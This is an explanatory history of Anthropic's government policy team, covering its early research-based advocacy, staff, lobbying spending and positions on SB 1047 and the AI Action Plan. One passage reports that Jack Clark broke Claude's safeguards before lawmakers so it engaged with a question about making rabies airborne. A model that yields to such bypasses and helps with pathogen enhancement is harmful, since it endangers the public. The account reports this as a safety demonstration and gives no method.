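# Anthropic's policy team, 2021 to 2025

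## Jack Clark's early policy work, 2021 to early 2023

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and researches how to make them safe. It is best known for the Claude series. Its policy team advises, informs and lobbies governments on the company's behalf. At various times the company has called this work public policy, external affairs or global affairs. In the first two years, most of the team's public output came from Jack Clark, a co-founder and former technology reporter.

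Seven former employees of OpenAI, the lab that made the language model GPT-3 and later ChatGPT, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. All seven had left OpenAI in 2020, according to *Anthropic*, an organization chart by Pasricha (2025) for The Information. Built In's *Anthropic* attributes their departure to concern over OpenAI's lack of commitment to safety. A founder quoted by Contrary Research gave a milder account, saying that the group trusted one another and believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not settle a model's values. They made the company a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly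 "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Policy played no visible part in Anthropic's launch. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, it was looking for researchers, engineers and operational experts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to focus on research for the time being. By the next round, $580 million in 2022, the company had about 40 staff and was "building out teams and partnerships" to study the policy and societal impacts of its models.

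Clark covered distributed computer systems for The Register and then AI for Bloomberg before joining OpenAI. In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, his Bloomberg editor, Barr (2025), recalls telling him that the move was a terrible idea. Clark ran strategy and communications at OpenAI and became its policy director. He also helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on AI progress. In April 2018, he told a House subcommittee that AI policy needed work on ethics, the workforce and "AI measurement and forecasting" (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*), the last of which would occupy him at Anthropic.

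### What a company policy team does

A policy team tells its company what governments are planning, and tells governments what the company knows and wants. Some of this work is informing, such as explaining how a technology works, giving evidence at a hearing, or answering an official's question. Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, means trying to obtain a particular decision. The two overlap in practice, because explaining a problem to an official also affects which solutions look sensible.

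US law defines lobbying more narrowly. Broadly, a company must register its in-house lobbyists, meaning employees who spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying the federal government. Outside firms that lobby for clients file their own reports. These quarterly disclosures list who lobbied, on what issues and at what cost. Testimony before a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, and neither do written answers to an official's request for specific information or responses to a published call for comments. Much of the surviving record of Clark's first two years consists of these kinds of material, which lobbying disclosures do not cover.

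A few terms recur in Anthropic's dealings with governments. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Third-party testing is safety testing of a model by someone other than its developer. A transparency requirement legally obliges developers to publish their safety practices and risk assessments. Export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology abroad, here mainly to China. Federal preemption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2021 and 2022 the team asked for something more modest than most of these measures.

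### Predictability and surprise

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., February 2022) sets out the technical argument behind the team's early briefings. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are, on average, over a very broad range of text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. The relationship is a power law, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore estimate how much better a larger model will be in general before paying to train it.

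The developer cannot tell from that line which particular things the model will be able to do. GPT-3's arithmetic is the paper's clearest example. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Some of the jump may come from the scoring, because a sum with two correct digits out of three counts as wrong, so a model could improve steadily while its score stays near zero. Even then, someone who had to decide whether a model is safe to release, and had only the score to go on, would not see the improvement.

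Other abilities stay hidden because nobody has tested for them. Ganguli and his coauthors gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The models weren't built for this task, and Ganguli and his coauthors think they shouldn't be used for it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm designed to score that risk. Like COMPAS, it was also biased against Black defendants. When the descriptions included race, its rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS's ratio was lower, at 1.92, but COMPAS made this error more often for both groups.

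According to the paper's statement of contributions, Clark wrote it with Amodei and Deep Ganguli, a researcher on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. Ganguli did the experiments, while Clark drafted the first versions and built the main arguments about why companies develop large models and what might be done about it. He thought the incentives were bad. Because large models improve predictably, training one is a fairly safe investment, so more companies will do it and will want to sell the model, whether or not they know what it can do. Meanwhile, the people best placed to check these models from outside were falling behind. The computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, and academia's share of those experiments had dropped sharply.

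Several of the remedies in the paper became the team's standing requests. Ganguli and colleagues wanted public computing facilities for academics, and pointed out that training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly one to ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost five billion. They wanted better tools for evaluating models and more "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. They also wanted governments to support measuring and monitoring AI systems.

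### The case for monitoring

Six months earlier, Clark and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge had published a plan for that last request. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that AI kept catching governments off guard because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Officials convened experts when something came up, which was slow. Yet the field openly published plenty of usable data, including test results, papers and code, and governments could have used it to follow face recognition or synthetic video for years before companies sold either widely.

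Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time to show changes. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards, tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, but companies update their systems constantly, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing.

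The 2021 proposal relied mostly on predictability. If computing power is a rough guide to what a language model can do, a government that knows where the largest amounts are in use has an early warning of who will soon have a powerful system. The 2022 paper argued that models can also have surprising abilities, so forecasting would not be enough and somebody has to keep testing the finished models.

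The proposal was cautious about access. Governments would test commercially available systems as ordinary customers, and the paper expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal technology. It suggested starting with small pilots, such as prize competitions or a national record of harm from AI systems, and warned that a new measurement body might end up unconnected to the officials who make decisions. It predicted that if governments did nothing, legislation would be hurried and ill-informed, and private companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. Clark himself worked for a private company with an interest in how AI was measured. To address this risk, the paper recommended that core decisions and infrastructure belong to government.

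### The Senate testimony of September 2022

On September 29, 2022, Clark testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which put more than $50 billion into chip manufacturing and authorized further spending on research. The hearing was about the research spending. The committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024) lists six witnesses. Clark was the only one from a company developing large AI models, and the others came from universities, a quantum computing company and a blockchain center.

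In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), Clark asked Congress to fund the Act in full and to invest in measuring and monitoring AI development at home and abroad, so that the United States would know whether it was ahead. He supported the second request by citing competition with China, which he judged to be roughly level with the United States. Huawei, a Chinese company, had published the first public replication of GPT-3 within a year, and Chinese teams had produced 58% of the top papers on re-identification, the tracking of a person from one security camera to another.

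He also asked for large-scale experimental infrastructure in the form of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public computing facility for academic researchers. Clark wanted to pair it with testbeds, shared facilities where universities could try out AI systems on neglected or local problems. He wrote that a logistics system for the Port of Gulfport or the Port of Seattle would work better if port employees and nearby universities helped shape it. The two ports are in the home states of the committee's senior Republican (Mississippi) and its chair (Washington).

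Clark's remaining recommendation was for tools to test, evaluate and benchmark AI, with NIST in the lead. His reasoning came from the February paper, which he cited. Outside users had discovered that GPT-3 could do some basic programming, and outside researchers had found the bias in face recognition, so he argued that having more people run a wider range of tests should reveal more of what developers miss. He proposed that NIST send out fact-finding teams to learn where tests were most lacking, then build those tests. He also said Anthropic tried to use every outside test it could find.

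Everything on this list was something for the government to fund or build. Clark did not ask for binding duties on AI developers. He came closest when he expressed hope that the NAIRR might help identify "smart, lightweight regulations" (he later voiced doubts about strong regulation). His requests were easy to support for a committee that wanted to spend money on science, and they would have cost Anthropic nothing. In a footnote, he disclosed that an Anthropic model had written the conclusion, apart from a few changes he made.

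### The team's own account

The fullest early description of the policy team is a March 2023 reply to a reader who had asked why a long Anthropic post on safety left out policy. A colleague posted the reply on behalf of Clark, who was ill that day. Clark by then described himself as leading the team, and the reply listed its three main tasks.

Part of the team's work was educating policymakers about how AI systems change with scale and what that means for safety. Clark and Ganguli were briefing them on the argument of their 2022 paper. The team also promoted a few specific ideas. It had spent a lot of time on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, because Clark thought existing safety tests were poor and NIST was well placed to standardize better ones and spread them through government. It had also worked on the NAIRR as a way to let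 more people study large models for safety. The rest of its work was answering requests, and there had been a "huge uptick" in these in the few months since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The team tried to say yes to everyone, whatever their rank or the size of their country.

Clark openly said that he believed the team could give officials good information, and that he expected them, as the stakes rose, to give more weight to laboratories that had "'showed up' for them before it was strategic to do so". This was itself a long-term strategy, and it is somewhat at odds with a Twitter thread of August 2022, in which Clark (2022) complained that much policy work at large technology companies consists of getting government to look away from some area of technical progress. His answer, in the March account, was that his team gave impartial advice even when it was unfavorable to Anthropic.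 He recalled that when he showed Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, he broke its safeguards in front of the members so that it played along with a question about making rabies airborne. The demonstration exposed a fault in the company's product, but it also made the danger vivid, and a company that presents itself as a specialist in safety can benefit when officials take the danger seriously.

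The Societal Impacts researchers gave the policy team much of its material. They ran experiments on how models affect people, and the policy staff turned the results into briefings and recommendations. Societal Impacts also led Anthropic's research on red teaming, and the policy team helped with the paper and some of the research itself. Clark liked red teaming as a proposal for governments because it was "shovel ready", meaning that officials could back it at once for existing systems, and it might still be useful for larger ones. Few companies' policy staff co-write the technical papers they brief from, and this probably made Clark more credible as an explainer, though it also meant that officials were hearing about the risks from people whose employer built the models.

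It is unclear how many people did this work. Clark's account has no headcount, budget or tally of meetings, and no mention of lobbying contracts or new hires. He conceded that the team had not yet published an overview of what it did. The available staff figures, about 40 in 2022 and, according to Pasricha, roughly 300 in December 2023, cover the whole company and do not show the size of the policy team.

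Influence is even harder to judge from Clark's side of the conversation. Congress had ordered work on both the NIST framework and the NAIRR in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, while the founders were still setting up the company, so the team was backing projects that already had support in government. The printed record of the Senate hearing includes answers to senators' written follow-up questions from four of the six witnesses. Clark is not among them, perhaps because no senator had a question for him or because he never returned his answers.

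## Staff, offices and lobbying records

By the end of 2022, Clark had at least two colleagues who worked with governments. One was Jared Mueller, in external affairs. An undated promotional profile, me.sh's *Jared Mueller*, lists campaign jobs for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton and a later post at the Obama Foundation, but not the year he joined Anthropic. The best evidence that he had joined by the end of 2022 is LLMpeople's *Jared Mueller*, which lists him as a coauthor of Anthropic's December 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles.

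More is on record about the other colleague, Michael Sellitto. CNAS, a Washington think tank, made him an adjunct fellow in August 2022 and introduced him as Anthropic's Head of Geopolitics and Security Policy (CNAS, 2022). He had worked at the State Department and then, from 2015 to 2018, as a director for cybersecurity policy on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. He served under both Obama and Trump, and his record does not clearly show which party he favors. After leaving the NSC, he became the first employee of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

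As the team grew, what had been roughly one job in 2022 became three by 2026. Sellitto was still Head of Geopolitics and Security in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a speaker page for a Singapore conference on AI. He was Head of Global Affairs by November 2024, when he spoke in Paris (Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto*), and Head of International Policy in 2026 (Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*). By then Anthropic had a separate head of national security policy and a separate Head of Geopolitics, Thompson Paine, who had joined in early 2023 to work on products and sales, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Thompson Paine*.

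### The first lobbyists

Anthropic hired two outside lobbying firms, Aquia Group and Tower 19, in January 2023. It registered its first in-house lobbyist 14 months later, according to Oprysko's (2024) Politico article, *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*. Aquia's Stoney Burke had lobbied for Amazon's cloud business. A U.S. Senate (2024) lobbying record lists him as a former chief of staff to Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and a former aide to Representative Chet Edwards, a Texas Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Republican lobbyists founded Aquia and that Tower 19 leans Democratic.

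Rachel Appleton, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, joined in the fall of 2023. The company's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists her earlier jobs as legislative counsel to Representative Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington State, and then counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she worked for the Democrats. Under President Biden, she joined the Justice Department's legislative affairs office and then became chief policy officer of the Drug Enforcement Administration.

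Appleton registered on March 19, 2024, several months after she arrived. A company has 45 days to register once it employs someone who meets the legal definition of a lobbyist, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). If Anthropic followed that rule, Appleton spent her first months mostly on other policy work. The registration lists the subject of her lobbying as "Artificial intelligence policy".

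### The hires of 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic advertised for a Head of External Affairs to serve as "operational leader" of its policy work. This person would recruit staff, run campaigns and build systems for tracking results, so that the chief executive, the president and Clark, the head of policy, could meet people and set direction. Anthropic wanted candidates with at least 15 years' experience with state, federal and international issues. Two years earlier, Clark had described the policy team as briefing anyone who asked.

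Sarah Heck held this title by the time she took over the whole team in 2026. She came from the payments company Stripe, where she was head of entrepreneurship. Before that, she led work on global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the National Security Council under Obama.

Tarun Chhabra became head of national security policy in 2025. Under Biden he had been deputy assistant to the president and the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security. In that job he led the development of American export control policy and coordinated strategy for technology competition with China, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He had also been a speechwriter to a secretary of defense and worked at two think tanks, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). He knew the existing chip rules well, and Anthropic wanted them kept and tightened. Anthropic later described his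 team's task as building partnerships with national security officials in the United States and abroad.

Lists of registered lobbyists understate the size of Anthropic's policy team. Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, for almost 12 years and then served as Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. By mid-2025 he was a legislative analyst at Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, but the company did not list him as a lobbyist until early 2026. Neither Heck nor Chhabra appears among the company's in-house lobbyists on LegiList, a website that compiles federal filings.

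Two Republicans, Mary Croghan and Jared Powell, registered as lobbyists for Anthropic. Croghan had worked in Trump's first administration, at the housing department and then in the White House office that deals with the cabinet, and had been a senior Republican aide on the House Judiciary Committee. Powell had been press secretary, communications director and then chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, and worked in Congress until April 2025. Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a company that sells data on Congress. By the end of the year it had also registered Leah Harrelson Graham, who had served in George W. Bush's administration, and Brian Peters, a former aide to the Democrat Jay Inslee.

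The registered lobbyists were a mixed group, while the best-known senior hires came from Democratic administrations. A mocking Daily Beast item presented Anthropic as the Democrats' own AI company, and its list of Biden alumni included people who did not work on the policy team. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was an outside adviser to Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, joined in March 2025 as Head of Beneficial Deployments, a post outside the policy team.

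Other former officials worked for or advised Anthropic outside its policy team. Joel Meyer, previously at the Department of Homeland Security, ran the part of the public sector business that serves civilian federal agencies, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council to guide the use of its models in government, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reported. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists among the members David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Fontaine, who once advised the Republican senator John McCain. These people gave Anthropic contacts and advice, but their number doesn't indicate the policy team's size.

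### The Republican candidate

In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. The Information reported that the company called off the hire after further internal discussion and promoted Heck instead. Two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic's earlier hiring of Biden staff had already annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI.

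The reason for the change of mind is unknown. Clark told The Information that another government relations person would soon join as the main contact in Washington, reporting to Heck, but he would not name the person or say which party they came from. In late 2025 Anthropic was advertising for a *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations* in Washington, to fill either the same post or an additional one. Anthony Cimino, a former House Financial Services Committee staff member, is now the contact on the company's lobbying registration. Anthropic first listed him as a lobbyist in early 2026.

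The Information described Heck as an existing staff member who won a promotion, whereas Anthropic wrote in 2026 that she had joined as Head of External Affairs. Both accounts can be true if she joined with that title and took over government relations later.

### What the lobbying cost

Anthropic filed no lobbying reports of its own before March 2024, so the only figures for 2023 are the fees its two lobbying firms declared. The rest of the table gives the company's quarterly totals as LegiList records them. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is the amended one, which replaced an original figure of $910,000.

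| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (outside firms only) | | | | | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 | $3,130,000 |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 should already include what Anthropic paid outside firms. Under the House guidance, a company with in-house lobbyists must report all its lobbying expenses, including payments to lobbying firms. The firms report the same payments as income, so adding their figures to Anthropic's totals would count that money twice.

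Several published figures for Anthropic's lobbying spending count outside firms' fees twice by adding them to company totals that already include them. The Washington Examiner put spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million. Legis1 reached $4.94 million by the third quarter of 2025, with $3.92 million for the in-house team and $1.02 million for outside firms. Its in-house figure is also too high. Anthropic's quarterly totals through that quarter come to $3.01 million, and the $910,000 difference equals the amount in the original report for the second quarter of 2025, which Legis1 seems to have counted along with its replacement. Adding the firms' $280,000 for 2023 to Anthropic's own totals for 2024 and 2025 gives about $4.1 million for the three years.

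The 2023 figure of $280,000 is a little uncertain. Tower 19 registered its client as Aquia Group on behalf of Anthropic, which is how a subcontractor registers. Aquia may have paid Tower 19 out of its own fee, in which case both firms reported some of the same money. The Examiner gives $210,000 for the same year. The difference might come from double counting or a missing quarter.

The Examiner's inflated totals can still help separate outside firms' fees from Anthropic's other lobbying spending. They exceed Anthropic's own totals by $170,000 for the third quarter of 2025 and $260,000 for the fourth. If those differences are the fees, and Anthropic included the fees in its totals as it should have, outside firms received about a sixth of the money in the third quarter and almost a third in the fourth. Spending on everything else would have fallen from about $840,000 to $580,000, so the fourth-quarter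 drop in the total did not come from spending less on outside lobbyists.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by more than 150% in 2024. The number of companies lobbying on AI rose by about 40% that year, from 458 to 648, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of data from the campaign finance group OpenSecrets. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic still spent less than OpenAI, $360,000 compared with $560,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.6 million, more than OpenAI's $1 million but less than Meta's $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

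The reported federal lobbying expenses are good-faith estimates, which companies round to the nearest $10,000. They should cover the time any employee spends on federal lobbying, whether or not the employee is a registered lobbyist, so they should include a share of Clark's or Amodei's salary when either lobbies members of Congress. They exclude lobbying of state governments, such as Anthropic's work on California's AI bills, and anything the team did abroad.

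### The firms added in 2025

The outside firms Anthropic added in 2025 had stronger Republican connections than the original pair. Continental Strategy, headed by former Trump adviser Carlos Trujillo, began work in May. OpenSecrets (2025) found that the firm's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was more than 22 times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic, one of many companies buying access to the new administration, had paid Continental $180,000 by the end of September.

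Fierce Government Relations followed on November 1, less than a month after a public quarrel between Clark and the White House's AI adviser. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists six lobbyists, mostly from Republican offices. Jake Vreeburg had been policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik and for the House Republican Conference, and Patrick Clifton had been a special assistant to Trump in his first term. The stated subjects included Trump's AI Action Plan, export controls and energy permits, a longer list than Appleton's, which was three words long.

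The last lobbying firm Anthropic added in 2025 was Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, from December 17. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists four lobbyists, two of whom had worked for Republicans in Congress. One of them, David Peluso, had been chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers, as Powell had. The remaining two lobbyists disclosed no government posts. Avenue Solutions, which advertises its relationships with Democratic members and their staff, had also registered by early 2026. In March 2026, days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company hired Ballard Partners, another firm with strong ties to the Trump administration (Ben's Bites' *Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong Trump administration ties*).

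In the second half of 2025, Anthropic used outside firms to add Republican contacts without changing who ran the team. Such firms are quicker to hire than employees and easier to drop. Anthropic also sought party specialists for its own staff. In early 2026, it advertised an *External Affairs, US Federal* position for someone to build relationships specifically with House Democrats.

### Washington and abroad

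The Washington staff worked from a coworking space until 2026. In September 2025 Clark said that they had outgrown it and that Anthropic would double its staff in the city and open an official office the following year (Axios, *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*). The plan covered product, trust and safety, and policy staff, so it was not a plan to double the policy team. Axios did not report how many employees Anthropic already had in the city.

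By November 2025 the policy team had several parts. Anthropic was recruiting for a Central Policy group, which worked alongside federal and state affairs staff. The group would write position summaries, fact sheets and talking points, and would get the company's experts to agree on technical positions. In the early years Clark and the researchers had drafted much of this material.

Much less is public about policy staff in other countries. In early 2025 Anthropic advertised for a Head of External Affairs who would live in Washington or the San Francisco area and travel occasionally to places such as London and Brussels, though the job covered every region where Anthropic did business. Sellitto's appearances in Singapore and Paris show that the team dealt with foreign governments, but they do not show that it had staff living there. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that it was "quickly expanding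 our global policy footprint", without naming a country or giving a number. An office abroad might hold only sales staff or engineers, so its opening is not good evidence that Anthropic had policy staff there.

### The reorganization of 2026

In March 2026, Heck replaced Clark as head of public policy. Clark became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies how powerful AI will affect society. The institute began with about 30 people and combined three existing research teams: Economic Research; the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do; and Societal Impacts, which had supplied much of the policy team's early material.

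Clark told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that he had been considering such a move since November 2025, mainly because of the pace of AI progress. He felt he had spent more time that year on policy, such as a California transparency bill, than on AI research and other subjects he wanted to follow. In his new job, he returned to the research side of the work he had done with Ganguli in 2022. The change also put the researchers and the lobbyists under different managers.

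Reports of the team's growth conflict. Field wrote that it had "tripled in size in 2025, per Anthropic". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, which drew on company plans, described Anthropic as "tripling" the team in 2026. In its own announcement, Anthropic gave neither figure and said only that the team was growing. If both reports were right, the team would be nine times its size at the start of 2025, so one of them may have the year wrong. The number of registered lobbyists rose from four in the third quarter of 2025 to seven in the first quarter of 2026, which doesn't resolve the conflict.

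In August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and had worked in three presidential administrations, including in Obama's White House. He had also been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, since January, and he left it to take the job. He works in San Francisco and reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president (The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Heck, who took over Anthropic's policy work in March, was also to report to Amodei. The announcement of Cuéllar's appointment does not mention Heck, although his job includes that work.

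## What Anthropic asked governments to do under Biden and Trump

In 2022 Clark asked the Senate only for things the government would fund or build. By the summer of 2023 Anthropic was also asking for rules that could keep its own models off the market.

### Tests a model must pass

In April 2023, Anthropic proposed in *An AI policy tool for today* to raise NIST's AI budget by $15 million, three times the increase the agency had requested. In a June comment to the Commerce Department, it proposed requiring developers to let outsiders red-team advanced systems before release, either through a central body such as NIST or by giving researchers access. Anthropic summarized the comment in *Charting a path to AI accountability*.

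In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, a speech to the UN Security Council on July 18, Clark (2023) warned against leaving AI development solely to companies, which had the computers, data and money. He compared AI to a kind of labor that companies could sell at the speed of a computer, and expected it to bring them political influence. There were no agreed standards for testing frontier systems for misuse or discrimination, so companies knew more about these systems than governments did. Clark asked governments to invest in better tests but did not say what should happen to a model that failed one.

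A week later, Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. They found that current models supplied some of these steps, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of them within two or three years. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the previous Friday. Amodei suggested that Congress make testing compulsory and require models to pass before deployment. He conceded that this might slow AI development substantially, and said that this "may be a necessary outcome".

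Amodei also wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers, and to fund research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". That is in tension with the testing mandate, because if nobody can yet test models reliably, a pass mark may hold back safe models or let dangerous ones through. In 2023 Amodei treated this problem as a reason to fund better tests, but a year later Anthropic saw it as a reason to hold off on imposing standards.

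### Research computing and the ratchet

In February 2024 Clark asked the House Science Committee to fund the NAIRR, the public computing facility he had promoted since 2022, and endorsed the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it in law. He said Anthropic estimated that the cost of training a frontier model had risen from $1–5 million in 2020 to $50–100 million by 2023, and he thought a $1 billion model was possible by the end of 2025. He doubted that free access to companies' models could make up for the lack of public computing. Providing that access took money and staff time, and Anthropic had no good way of knowing whether it was supporting the best research.

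Clark published his doubts about regulation that June in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part in 2019, while he worked there, because the company feared misuse. He wrote that the misuses came later, with much better models, and had so far mattered less than he expected. Holding the model back had also spurred other groups to copy it. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, and he thought nobody could control a technology whose price fell that fast.

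He concluded from this that people who worry about a future risk tend to propose giving a regulator a lot of authority, which remains even if they have misjudged the timing or severity. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, so a government will keep at least the power it receives today. He therefore increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, make large open models harder to release, pause AI worldwide or create new agencies. As a warning, he cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appeared to have discouraged reactor construction. He preferred a few measures that would be good in any future, and he was still confident about government monitoring, which he had recommended for years.

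Governments do sometimes give power back. Congress deregulated American air fares in 1978, and the board that had set them later closed. Clark conceded that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, so his argument is a better case for waiting than for never regulating. He also did not withdraw Amodei's proposal. The power to license AI development is broader than the power to test models before release, but a government that can block a release still has the kind of power Clark had become wary of.

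### SB 1047

The next month Anthropic had to take a position on a bill, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to adopt a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing models and preventing catastrophes. The testing would have to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could sue a developer over an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance.

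In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written but promised to do so if the legislature made every change on a long list. The main change would replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. A developer would have to publish a plan and be honest about it, but could decide what went in it. If a catastrophe followed (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage), the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

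Anthropic argued from its own experience. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it tests models for dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards as those abilities grow. Its leaders had spent months on the policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. The company thought a state agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong things. Its other requests included:

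- eliminating the Frontier Model Division;
- dropping rules on uniform pricing and on identifying large cloud customers;
- giving developers 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report a safety incident;
- limiting the whistleblower rules to employees who report false statements about the plan or breaches of it;
- making a developer lock away a dangerous model instead of deleting it.

Deterrence leaves a gap, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, however many people it has harmed. In arguing for deterrence, Anthropic wrote that skeptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people.

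The legislature went about halfway toward what Anthropic had asked for. In a letter of August 21 to Governor Gavin Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It reasoned that developers would have to adopt safety plans and describe them truthfully to the public, that the liability rules would favor companies with good plans, and that the burden looked manageable. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for developers' private auditors. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic also remained concerned about the rules on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers.

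Anthropic had promised its support only for the full set of changes, and it did not get all of them. Amodei gave Newsom a list of the bill's pros and cons but never asked him to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

On October 31, five days before the presidential election, Anthropic turned its view of SB 1047 into general advice in *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act within 18 months. It wanted them to make developers publish safety policies and risk evaluations, find some way to verify them, give companies a reason to adopt strong policies, and keep the rules simple. Anthropic preferred a federal law, which could override state laws, but wanted states to act if Congress was too slow.

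### The AI Action Plan and energy

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 and wrote of American "dominance", whereas Amodei had written in 2023 of keeping a lead. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, and to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which did such testing at the Commerce Department. It said the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. It asked the administration only to encourage companies to disclose more, though it had proposed a legal duty to disclose the previous October.

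The request for energy was new. In Amodei's 2023 testimony and Clark's of February 2024, energy comes up only as something AI might make cheaper. Now Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It asked for faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, and power plants and data centers on federal land. It warned that developers might otherwise move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal. Anthropic needs data centers, so this request served its business more directly than anything it had requested in 2023.

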